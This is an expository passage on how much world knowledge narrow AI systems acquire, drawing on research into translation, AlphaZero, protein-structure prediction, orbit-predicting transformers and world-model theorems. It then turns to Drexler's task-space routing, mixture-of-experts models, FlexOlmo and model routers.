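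Translation systems still often make mistakes of meaning in everyday use. The Hunyuan team examined 5,000 translations by its previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. Its new model reduced the share of translations with a mistranslation by 43%, but many remain.

### Names and looking things up

Translating names requires knowledge that grammar and reasoning cannot replace. The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden*, which a system translating word for word into English would render as *The Young Holden*. Conia, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a contest, *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, on translating such names from English into ten languages. They took the items from Wikidata, a free database of people, places, books and other things that gives their names in many languages, and kept only those whose names differ a lot between English and four other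 European languages. GPT-4 wrote a short question about each item, and at least three native speakers translated it.

The test contains 49,606 sentences across the ten languages. The main measure is the percentage of names that the system translates into one of the accepted versions. Random guessing would score practically zero, because the system has to produce the name rather than choose it from two options. The organisers also used COMET, a neural network that rates overall translation quality.

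| Entry | How it got the names | Names correct | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o + Wikidata + RAG | Received the item's Wikidata identifier | 88.5% | 95.0 |
| Salt-Full-Pipeline | Looked them up, with a language model | 77.1% | 91.8 |
| Salt-MT-Pipeline | Looked them up, with a conventional translator | 71.7% | 92.5 |
| PromptGPT | From the language model alone | 46.7% | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o + RAG | Retrieved material, but had no identifier | 45.3% | 91.7 |
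| FineTuned-MT | From a tuned conventional translator alone | 33.7% | 90.3 |

The last five entries are nearly equal in general quality as measured by COMET, with scores within about two points of one another, but their accuracy on names ranges from 34% to 77%.

A conventional translator that could look names up did much better than a general language model that relied only on its own weights. The team behind the translator, SALT, searched Wikidata for the name in the target language before translating. This fits Drexler's suggestion that a system with access to an efficient outside resource needn't hold the same knowledge itself. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right entry. Both GPT-4o systems in the table came from the same team, and its accuracy nearly doubled when the organisers told the system which item the sentence was about.

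Even then, no system got above 89.1%. Sometimes a system had the correct name but used a literal translation instead, and sometimes it put the name in the wrong grammatical form for the sentence.

The contest's design favours systems that look names up in Wikidata, because every item came from there and the human translators had the Wikidata names as a hint. The language models in the contest also date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well have memorised more names. Knowing that *Il giovane Holden* is the Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is shallow knowledge, since it requires no familiarity with the novel, but a system needs an enormous number of such facts to translate well across every field.

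### Where the knowledge came from

Most of the world knowledge in today's translators seems to come from general training. Systems that learned only from sentence pairs did little better than chance on commonsense choices. On the material that He and colleagues wrote, general language models of the same period did somewhat better. BERT and GPT-2, which had never trained as translators, reached almost 72% at picking the sensible English sentence. By the formula above, that is equivalent to knowing the answers to a little over two items in five. A translation network that had first trained on ordinary text correctly translated the sentence about school bags, with pupils carrying them.

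The comparison is not entirely fair to translation, because the older networks trained on much less text. Fifty million sentence pairs of 25 words each come to 1.25 billion words on the source side. Llama 2 trained on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a thousand times as much. To separate the effect of the task from that of the amount of text, one would have to train two networks of the same size on equal amounts of text, one to translate and one to predict the next word, and test both on the same facts. The translator might learn a great deal. But people have translated only a small fraction of what they have written, so a developer who wants a translator to know about corrosion or phlogiston will find far more on either subject in ordinary text.

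Drexler's prediction about incentives has held up better than the idea that a translation system would learn about the world by translating. As he expected, developers added broader and deeper knowledge, but they did so by starting from general models that already had it. These models also appeal to developers because they write fluently and can handle long documents. The results for Gemma 3 suggest that, past a certain point, training on translation raises the average score more than extra knowledge would.

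A dedicated translator built in this way has broad knowledge but a narrow task scope. Developers first make a general system, then confine it to one use through instructions or tuning. Its general abilities may remain, as they do in Tower+. So such a translator doesn't show that developers can get broad knowledge by building only narrow systems.

Another arrangement, which worked well in the contest on names, is for a translator with modest knowledge of its own to consult a separate source. It worked there because each name has a database entry that the translator only needs to copy, with the right ending. The pronoun in the sentence about the aluminium plate has no such entry. To get outside help, a translator would first have to detect that the choice between *il* and *elle* depends on a fact about corrosion, and then query a service that could supply that fact.

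## What other single-purpose systems learn about their subject

Drexler left open how many narrow tasks require deep knowledge. Systems trained for only one task are a better test of this than today's translators, most of which begin as general language models. Researchers have closely studied some that play chess, or that predict the shapes of proteins or the paths of planets. All of them perform their tasks well, but they differ greatly in how much they have learned about their subjects.

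### Chess

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game. Its neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A search procedure then explores possible continuations, applying the network to the positions it reaches. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network gradually improves as it is trained to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

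McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with separate formulas for things like king safety and how freely the pieces can move. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether the position contains a fork. They ran positions from human games through the network, recorded the numbers in each of its 20 layers, and fitted a linear probe for each concept. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict the concept's score. Because the probe does so little calculation, if it predicts king safety accurately, the network has probably already computed most of what is needed to score it.

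The usual measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² for predictions of Stockfish's overall score of a position exceeded 0.75 by the tenth layer, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's internal numbers than from the board. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead before any search begins.

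The probe's mistakes included 12 test positions in which it rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for such captures because Stockfish's search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

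A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The network might represent something that usually accompanies king safety, rather than king safety itself. The probes also failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they limited each probe to a few of the network's numbers.

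AlphaZero may also know things about chess that people don't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network for concepts behind its plans, representing each as a vector. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from the vectors for human games and that another AI system could learn and use. They then tested four leading grandmasters on positions illustrating these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board.

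All four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. The sample is small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. But these results would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised positions or learned a few crude rules.

AlphaZero also seems to have moved beyond its first rules of thumb as it trained. McGrath and colleagues found that early in training, its estimate of who would win depended mainly on which side had more pieces. King safety and mobility became important much later. This is plausibly because counting pieces predicts the winner well enough when both players are weak, but not when both can exploit an exposed king. But AlphaZero's knowledge covers only chess and has gaps, since other researchers have found that altered inputs can mislead the system.

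### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, roughly the one with the lowest energy. In principle, one could predict the shape from the chain and the laws of physics. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts these shapes very accurately, also uses evidence from evolution by comparing the protein with related proteins from other species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together across these proteins, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other.

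AlphaFold gets much worse without this evidence. With enough of it, a system might work out which parts touch and assemble the shape without learning any physics. But Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold learned some physics as well. Predicting a fold by physics requires an energy function, which scores any arrangement, and a way to search through an enormous number of arrangements. They propose that AlphaFold learned an approximate energy function and uses the evolutionary evidence for the search. In support, they show that AlphaFold can rank candidate structures by quality.

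Whatever AlphaFold learned is probably not accurate everywhere. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold was good at predicting which proteins attach to the protein LC8, and that its scores correlated with how strongly they attach in experiments. The study also found evidence that AlphaFold had learned an energy function, but concluded that this function probably resembles the natural one only near its low points, where proteins settle. This is to be expected, since AlphaFold learned from finished structures, which contain little information about the energy of a half-folded chain.

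Later systems, including AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, also predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, will sit in a protein. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its correct position in 80.5% of cases on a standard benchmark, and in 93.2% when the input specified the protein pocket. Two ångströms is slightly more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

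A system may place a molecule this precisely without having learned what holds it there. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by changing the proteins. In some tests they altered a binding site so that the molecule should no longer bind, but the systems kept placing it there.

The systems may instead have learned that proteins of this general kind hold this molecule in this spot. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports this explanation. It found that accuracy depended strongly on how similar the test case was to the training data, however the researchers defined success. Sometimes a system never generated the correct position. At other times it did, but ranked a wrong candidate higher, an error that a good energy function should help to prevent.

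The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different systems and tasks. Researchers have also determined structures for only a small fraction of the possible combinations of proteins and drug-like molecules, so the later systems had less to learn from. But the results with altered binding sites show that a system can score above 80% on a benchmark without reliable knowledge of what causes the outcome it predicts.

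### Planetary motion

Planets offer a cleaner test, because the underlying physics is simple and completely known. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where it will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, about which Kepler's ellipses reveal nothing.

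In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what kind of knowledge a network gains by predicting orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, giving it a small number of correct answers. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law all along. They also ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers on the network's predicted forces for five different samples of solar systems. The program found a different wrong formula for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance between the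 planet and its star. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The comparison system had an advantage, because a planet's mass cannot be worked out from its path. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit around a much heavier star, but the force on the heavy one is greater. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which did no better.

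A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn mainly which moves are legal. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. A system that only has to predict a legal move can treat two boards with the same legal moves as identical, so training does little to make it distinguish them.

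This partial knowledge was still useful. After fine-tuning, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves identified which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

A system can fail a test like this even if it has the knowledge. Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models a list of a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the missing ones. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did badly. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied, or to apply it.

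Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that changes to how a network learns can lead it to represent forces. Vafa and colleagues' network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing showed which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It therefore had to learn how places are arranged in space as well as how planets move, and it learned the arrangement only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

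They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.9).

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction. If **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass, then over a short time step Δ*t*

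**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*) Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. A network given only two positions has too little of the curve to extend, so it needs the last term, but a network given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

The networks that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. The network in this experiment therefore learned about forces only when the researchers took away this more accurate method. Even then, it learned only part of Newton's law. Every star in the simulations had the same mass, so the network did not need to learn how force depends on mass.

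### When an agent must have a model of its environment

These experiments all concern particular networks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about any agent that is good enough at reaching a wide range of goals, however it was built or trained.

The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a good approximation of all these probabilities, which could be used to simulate the environment.

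Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as collecting a parcel, taking it to the third floor and returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

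The proof shows how to extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a delivery robot regularly pushes a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer wants to find this figure without watching the door. The observer gives the robot the goal of pushing the door 100 times and winning a bet on how often it opens. Before it starts, the robot has to press a left button to bet on at most *k* openings, or a right button to bet on more than *k*.

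A perfect robot chooses the likelier bet. When *k* is 0, it presses the right button, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. The observer repeats the question with increasing values of *k*. The robot still presses the right button at 29 and switches to the left at 30. The observer divides 30 by 100 to get 0.3. Asking similar questions about every state, action and outcome reveals the whole world model.

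A less competent robot might switch too early or too late, because it can sometimes choose the worse bet and still meet the required standard. The theorem limits the resulting error. If P is the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201, since each push counts as two sub-goals (reaching the door and getting the right outcome) and the button as one. For a door that opens 30% of the time, the formula gives these limits on the error, in percentage points:

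| Pushes | Depth of goal | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 46 |
| 100 | 201 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The possible error is smaller when the agent is more competent or its goals are longer. Even a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible robot must have fairly accurate information about the door if it maintains that rate on goals with 20,001 sub-goals. For a nearly perfect agent, the error shrinks faster than the table suggests.

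Rare events are an exception. If the door opened on only one push in a thousand, the limit for 100 pushes and δ = 0.1 would be about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the true probability of 0.1%. The robot could treat the door as permanently locked and still satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have a world model. Suppose the robot only has to choose which of two doors is more likely to open on the next push. It needs to know that the red door is a better choice than the blue one, but it would choose the same door whether the chances were 90% and 20% or 31% and 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind don't narrow the range of possible values for any single probability. Longer goals, however, allow bets on how often something will happen, and choosing well between those bets requires knowing more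 than which outcome is more likely.

In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. It also shows that less general agents must contain a world model too.

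The theorem shows that one can work out the information from an agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It doesn't apply directly to AlphaZero, whose only goal is to win. But the proof needs only a small family of either-or goals. Richens and colleagues infer that to do some sets of simple tasks well, an agent must learn enough, in principle, to do any task in the same environment. That supports Drexler's idea that narrow tasks can require deep knowledge, though that knowledge may cover an environment no larger than a warehouse.

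### What makes a narrow task demand deep knowledge

How deeply a system has to understand its subject seems to depend partly on how varied its inputs are. If the same cases keep coming up, it can memorise the answers. Chess has far too many positions to memorise, but they all concern one subject, so AlphaZero's training kept adding to the same knowledge. Translation has even more varied inputs, but they are spread over every subject people write about, so a translation system benefits from knowing a little about thousands of topics, such as corrosion and phlogiston.

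How far ahead a system has to look also matters. AlphaZero has to judge a position by a result that may be fifty moves away, whereas a translation system's job ends when it returns the text. An early choice in a translation can still turn out to be wrong. A novel might introduce "my cousin" in chapter 1 and reveal only in chapter 12 that the cousin is a woman, but a system translating it into French has to choose between *cousin* and *cousine* from the start. If the system has the whole book, it can check chapter 12, which is much easier than predicting it.

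The theorem about one-step agents covers only agents that have to pick the best action. Training a translation network on sentence pairs also rewards accurate probabilities, so the theorem doesn't imply that translation systems can do without knowledge of the world. However, they don't have to plan, which would add further pressure to learn about the world.

The last condition is whether a shortcut works as well as understanding. For predicting how planets move, fitting an ellipse worked better than calculating a force. Translation has many shortcuts, such as using a chemistry glossary or assuming that "it" refers to the first noun. These usually work, but they fail on sentences like Davis's about the trophy and the suitcase. Translation therefore benefits from very broad knowledge but only occasionally requires deep knowledge.

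Many commercial tasks probably have more in common with predicting orbits than with chess. A service can forecast tomorrow's electricity demand well from the weather forecast, the calendar and yesterday's demand, without learning why people turn on their ovens. Managing a forest ought to reward a deep understanding of trees, because its consequences last for decades. But a system can learn from those consequences only if it observes them, in reality or in a good simulation. AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn the result of each one, while a forestry service would have to wait fifty years to find out whether it had planted the right species.

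Developers can make a task more demanding by removing shortcuts, for example by training a structure predictor on altered binding sites or a translator on many pairs of sentences like Davis's. This improves the product if customers care about such cases. But Liu and colleagues got their network to represent forces by hiding most of the planet's path from it, and its predictions got worse. A company that sells orbit predictions would have kept the more accurate network, which represented ellipses, and its service would be little help to a company that needed to know the force on a satellite.

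## Matching tasks to a set of services

A set of services can provide the knowledge of its members only if each task reaches a service that can do it. Drexler approaches this problem through the idea of a task space, which he presents both as a way to think about coverage and as a design developers could build.

A task space is an arrangement of tasks in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile covering the tasks it can perform, so a service that translates any text is a larger tile than one that translates only contracts. Gaps between tiles are tasks for which nobody has built a service.

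Developers would build such a space by jointly training the networks that turn tasks and services into vectors, so that each task lands near the services that do it well. A task's position would encode the kind of task, its subject, the form of the output and practical limits such as speed. For example, one image task might call for a depth map of a city street, and another for a quick warning about obstacles on Mars. Choosing a service then means finding the nearest service vector, which is fast even in a huge set. Drexler cites a 2017 algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor.

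### Three services in two dimensions

Suppose the space has only two dimensions. The first is 1 if the input is text and −1 if it is an image. The second is 1 if the output is a label from a list and −1 if it is newly written text. There are three services:

| Service | Input | Output | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Text | Text | (1, −1) |
| Text sorter | Text | Label | (1, 1) |
| Photo tagger | Image | Label | (−1, 1) |

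A shop wants to sort its emails, some of which include photographs, into orders and complaints. The task's vector is (0.6, 0.8), because the input is mostly text and the output is nearly always a label. Its cosine similarity to the text sorter is

(0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) / (1 × √2) = 0.99

The similarity is 0.14 for the photo tagger and −0.14 for the translator, so the text sorter gets the job.

The shop also wants written descriptions of its product photographs for blind customers. This task takes an image as input and produces text, so its vector is (−1, −1). Its similarity is 0 to the translator, 0 to the photo tagger and −1 to the text sorter. None of these services fits the task. The translator can't accept a photograph, and the photo tagger would return only a label such as "shoe" rather than a description.

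A program that picks the nearest service also needs a minimum similarity, perhaps 0.7 in this example. Without one, it would never report a gap, because some service is always nearest. In a real system, developers would have to set the minimum from records of how well services had performed at various distances. Drexler expects the distance between a task and a service to predict performance in a good embedding.

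Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so it treats (1, 1) and (3, 3) as the same task. If harder tasks had longer vectors pointing in the same direction, simple addition and an unproved theorem would go to the same service. Difficulty therefore needs its own dimension or a separate check. Drexler allows for selection criteria that distance doesn't capture.

### Building a service for a gap

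Drexler backs up the ordinary services with slower ones that build new services. A client provides a task description, usually with examples and a way to score results, and receives a trained system. He compares such a service to a broad tile with a long delay.

A development service can shorten the delay by starting from nearby services. To build a service that describes photographs, it could join the part of the photo tagger that turns an image into a vector to the part of the translator that turns a vector into text. The captioning systems that Drexler cites have this structure. The development service would then have to train the two parts together on photographs that people had already described, because the translator's part has only received vectors computed from sentences.

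If no existing part is close enough, the task passes to an even broader service, which uses more resources and does AI research. It might search through network designs, training methods and datasets, and delegate parts of the search to narrower services.

Whether a new service is worth building depends on how often people will use it. If a service that describes photographs costs $5,000 to build, and a person would charge $2 per photograph, the service pays for itself after 2,500 photographs, ignoring running costs. A task that comes up once may not justify the expense. Some tasks, such as those in forestry, also lack the examples or feedback that training requires.

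### When coverage is affordable

The photo-description system reused one part that reads images and another that writes text. Whether a set of services can cover a large range of tasks at a reasonable cost depends on this kind of reuse.

Suppose six attributes describe every task: input format, language, subject, kind of output, intended reader and length. If each attribute has ten possible values, there are a million (10⁶) types of task. If developers had to build a service for each type and collect 1,000 training examples for it, they would need a billion examples. But if they could handle each attribute separately, they would need only 6 × 10 = 60 components and, with 1,000 examples each, 60,000 examples.

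Sixty components are enough only if each one can do its part without regard to the other attributes. A component that writes in French would have to work equally well whether the subject was football or contract law. If the right treatment of one attribute depends on another, developers need a component for each combination of their values. There are 15 ways to pick two attributes out of six, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so handling every pair takes 1,500 components. The number rises quickly as more attributes interact:

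| Attributes that must be handled together | Groups of attributes | Combinations in each group | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 15 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 15 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The number of components stays manageable if there are only a few interactions between attributes. If only language and subject interact, developers need 100 components for that pair and 40 for the other four attributes, or 140 altogether.

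The English legal term "consideration" is an example of such an interaction. It means what each party to a contract gives in return for the other's promise, and French law has no exact equivalent. Someone translating a contract needs to know how the two legal systems differ, and a French component and an English contract law component might both lack that knowledge. The sentence about the aluminium plate is easier to divide. A chemistry component can work out that the plate corrodes faster, and a French component can supply the feminine pronoun. This works only if the French component can find out which object "it" refers to, so whether a task can be divided depends partly on what information the components can exchange.

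Research on modular networks has found the same condition. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), which argues for replacing general models with groups of specialised ones, discusses in its survey section how many examples a network needs as its inputs gain dimensions. The number tends to grow for an undivided network, but on controlled benchmarks a network of sparsely connected modules could manage with a constant number, provided that its division into modules matched the structure of the task. The researchers who design such a benchmark know its structure. Nobody has a similar description of everything people might ask an AI system to do, so developers would have to discover which attributes are separable, and would sometimes get it wrong.

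### Experts inside a single network

Developers have tried selection by nearness on a very large scale inside individual networks. A mixture of experts sends each piece of its input to a few of its many sub-networks, which are called experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the form of this design that Drexler discusses in his report. A small component, the router, multiplies the input vector *x* by a matrix *W* to get one score for each expert. It keeps the *k* highest scores and turns them into weights:

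G(*x*) = softmax(TopK(*xW* + noise, *k*))

*y* = G(*x*)₁E₁(*x*) + G(*x*)₂E₂(*x*) + … + G(*x*)ₙEₙ(*x*)

Here Eᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *y* is the combined output. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, those experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other experts get a weight of zero, so the network doesn't have to run them and can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one input.

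Each column of *W* is a vector that represents one expert, and the expert's score is the inner product of that vector with *x*. This is cosine similarity without scaling the vectors to length one. The router is therefore a small version of Drexler's task space, with experts in place of services.

Without a correction, the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. They get more training and improve faster, so the router sends them even more of the input. In one experiment by Shazeer and colleagues, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. When they added a penalty for uneven use, this fell to 1.14 times, and the model predicted text considerably better. A set of commercial services could have a similar problem if the most popular ones collected most of the data.

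The researchers also built translation systems with up to 2,048 experts in a layer, four of which processed each word. The English–French system had 31 times as many parameters as Google's existing translator but used less than half the computation per word, and its translations were closer to human ones. A multilingual version covering 12 language pairs did better than Google's earlier shared network on 11 of them and better than the separate single-pair networks on eight. Much of the improvement probably came from the extra capacity, since the multilingual system had more parameters than all 12 separate networks combined.

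Drexler cites this work as evidence that systems divide their labour spontaneously. But the divisions don't resemble those between professions. One expert handled the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "taken a leading", and another responded to words about speed, including "rapidly", "swift" and "quick".

### Whether experts divide by subject

Later researchers disagreed about what experts specialise in. Some found experts for broad subjects such as biology or computer code, while others found that routing depended mainly on particular words or grammar. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that most experts specialise in tasks narrower than a whole subject but broader than recognising a word.

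Researchers examined hundreds of experts in three language models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it had most changed the model's internal vectors, and asked another language model to describe its role in one sentence. A language model then used that description to pick out new passages on which the expert was active. Its score on this task was above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, for most experts. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another continued text about Iranian provinces and counties, and a third supplied the rules vocabulary of role-playing games. A fourth was closer to a subject specialist and worked mostly on patents and legal documents.

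Herbst and colleagues also sorted one model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's output favoured particular groups. In the later layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10, which the researchers take as evidence against broad subject experts. The individual descriptions are stronger evidence, because part of this difference is to be expected when a finer division of the vocabulary usually reveals more differences between any two experts.

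The subject specialisation may exist at a smaller scale. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons inside the experts of six models, using texts that included mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They scored each neuron by its contribution to the output, taking into account the weight the router gave to its expert, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer for each type of text.

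Two samples of the same type shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different types and about 6% expected from random selection. The neurons for a subject were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons important for only one type of text, and the router sent those experts more text of that type. This explains how one researcher could find that experts favour certain subjects while another found no clear boundaries between them.

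Zhou and colleagues found that the format of a task also matters. Multiple-choice questions and requests for written answers shared only about 35% of their top neurons, even when the content was of the same kind. In terms of the coverage arithmetic, subject and output format were not fully separate in these models.

These findings support Drexler's idea that a large system can work well by activating only the parts nearest to each input. They lend less support to the idea that those parts will be useful services. A developer couldn't remove one expert from such a model and sell it as a chemistry service, because the model's knowledge of chemistry is spread across many experts that depend on the rest of the network.

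### Experts trained on separate data

The experts in those models were trained together on the same data, whereas Drexler's services would come from many developers, each with their own data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement closer to Drexler's, intended for organisations such as hospitals that can't share their records.

They first trained a model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. They then simulated seven organisations with private collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each organisation received the public model and added a copy of its feed-forward networks, the parts that serve as experts. It trained only this copy and a router vector, using 50 billion tokens of its own data. The original networks stayed in place unchanged, so each new expert learned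 to work alongside the same public one.

Each expert's router vector started as the average embedding of documents from its organisation's collection. Drexler had wondered whether embeddings of training data could help to place trained networks in a task space, and FlexOlmo uses them in almost exactly this way. Shi and colleagues combined the experts into one network and stacked their vectors to form the router's matrix. This required no further training, although tuning the router on similar public documents improved the results slightly. The full model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token.

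For comparison, they trained seven ordinary models, each by continuing to train the public model on a single collection. The table gives some of the scores and the averages over all 11 groups of tests.

| Model | Maths | Code | News writing | Poetry | Exam questions (MMLU) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 55.9 | 42.4 |
| Maths only | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 28.0 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
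| Code only | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| News only | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 26.9 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| Creative writing only | 1.7 | 0.0 | 56.9 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 52.4 |

The specialised models did well in their own subjects and mostly got worse at everything else. Picking the best of the eight separate models for each group of tests would give an average score of 51.8, and FlexOlmo did slightly better. It scored somewhat lower than this selection on mathematics, code and poetry but higher on exam questions and other general tests, for which no single collection was ideal.

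The experts fit together only because of how they were prepared. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score was 46.7 before any tuning of the router. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the public expert alongside them, the average fell to 38.8 and the maths score fell from 51.5 to 19.3. Developers who had not agreed on a common starting model couldn't expect to join their networks this way, though they could still offer them as separate services.

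A mixture of experts trained jointly, rather than separately, on all the data in the smaller experiment averaged 51.5, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo after tuning, although the joint model used about twice as much computation. With equal computation and half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3.

In FlexOlmo, at least, a subject did correspond to a removable part. Without the news expert, FlexOlmo got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. This division came from the training, since only that expert had learned from the news collection. But every expert also relied on the public model, which had already learned from a trillion tokens about all kinds of subjects. FlexOlmo shows that specialists can add to a broad system, which is easier than building one from specialists alone.

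### Choosing among language models

Other routers choose among complete language models, sending each question to one that is likely to answer it correctly at a low price. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, compared 12 such routers, three commercial and nine open-source, on 8,400 questions. To cover a wide range of subjects, they followed the Dewey Decimal library classification, leaving out religion. They also ran 42 individual models on the questions and called a question hard if at most four models answered it correctly, and easy if at least 20 did.

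| Router | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 27.5% | $14.02 |
| Azure-Router | 68.1% | 93.3% | 59.5% | 17.9% | $0.54 |
| NotDiamond | 68.0% | 92.5% | 61.9% | 15.1% | $9.34 |
| CARROT | 67.2% | 95.0% | 58.0% | 9.0% | $2.06 |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | 95.9% | 56.8% | 7.1% | $0.15 |
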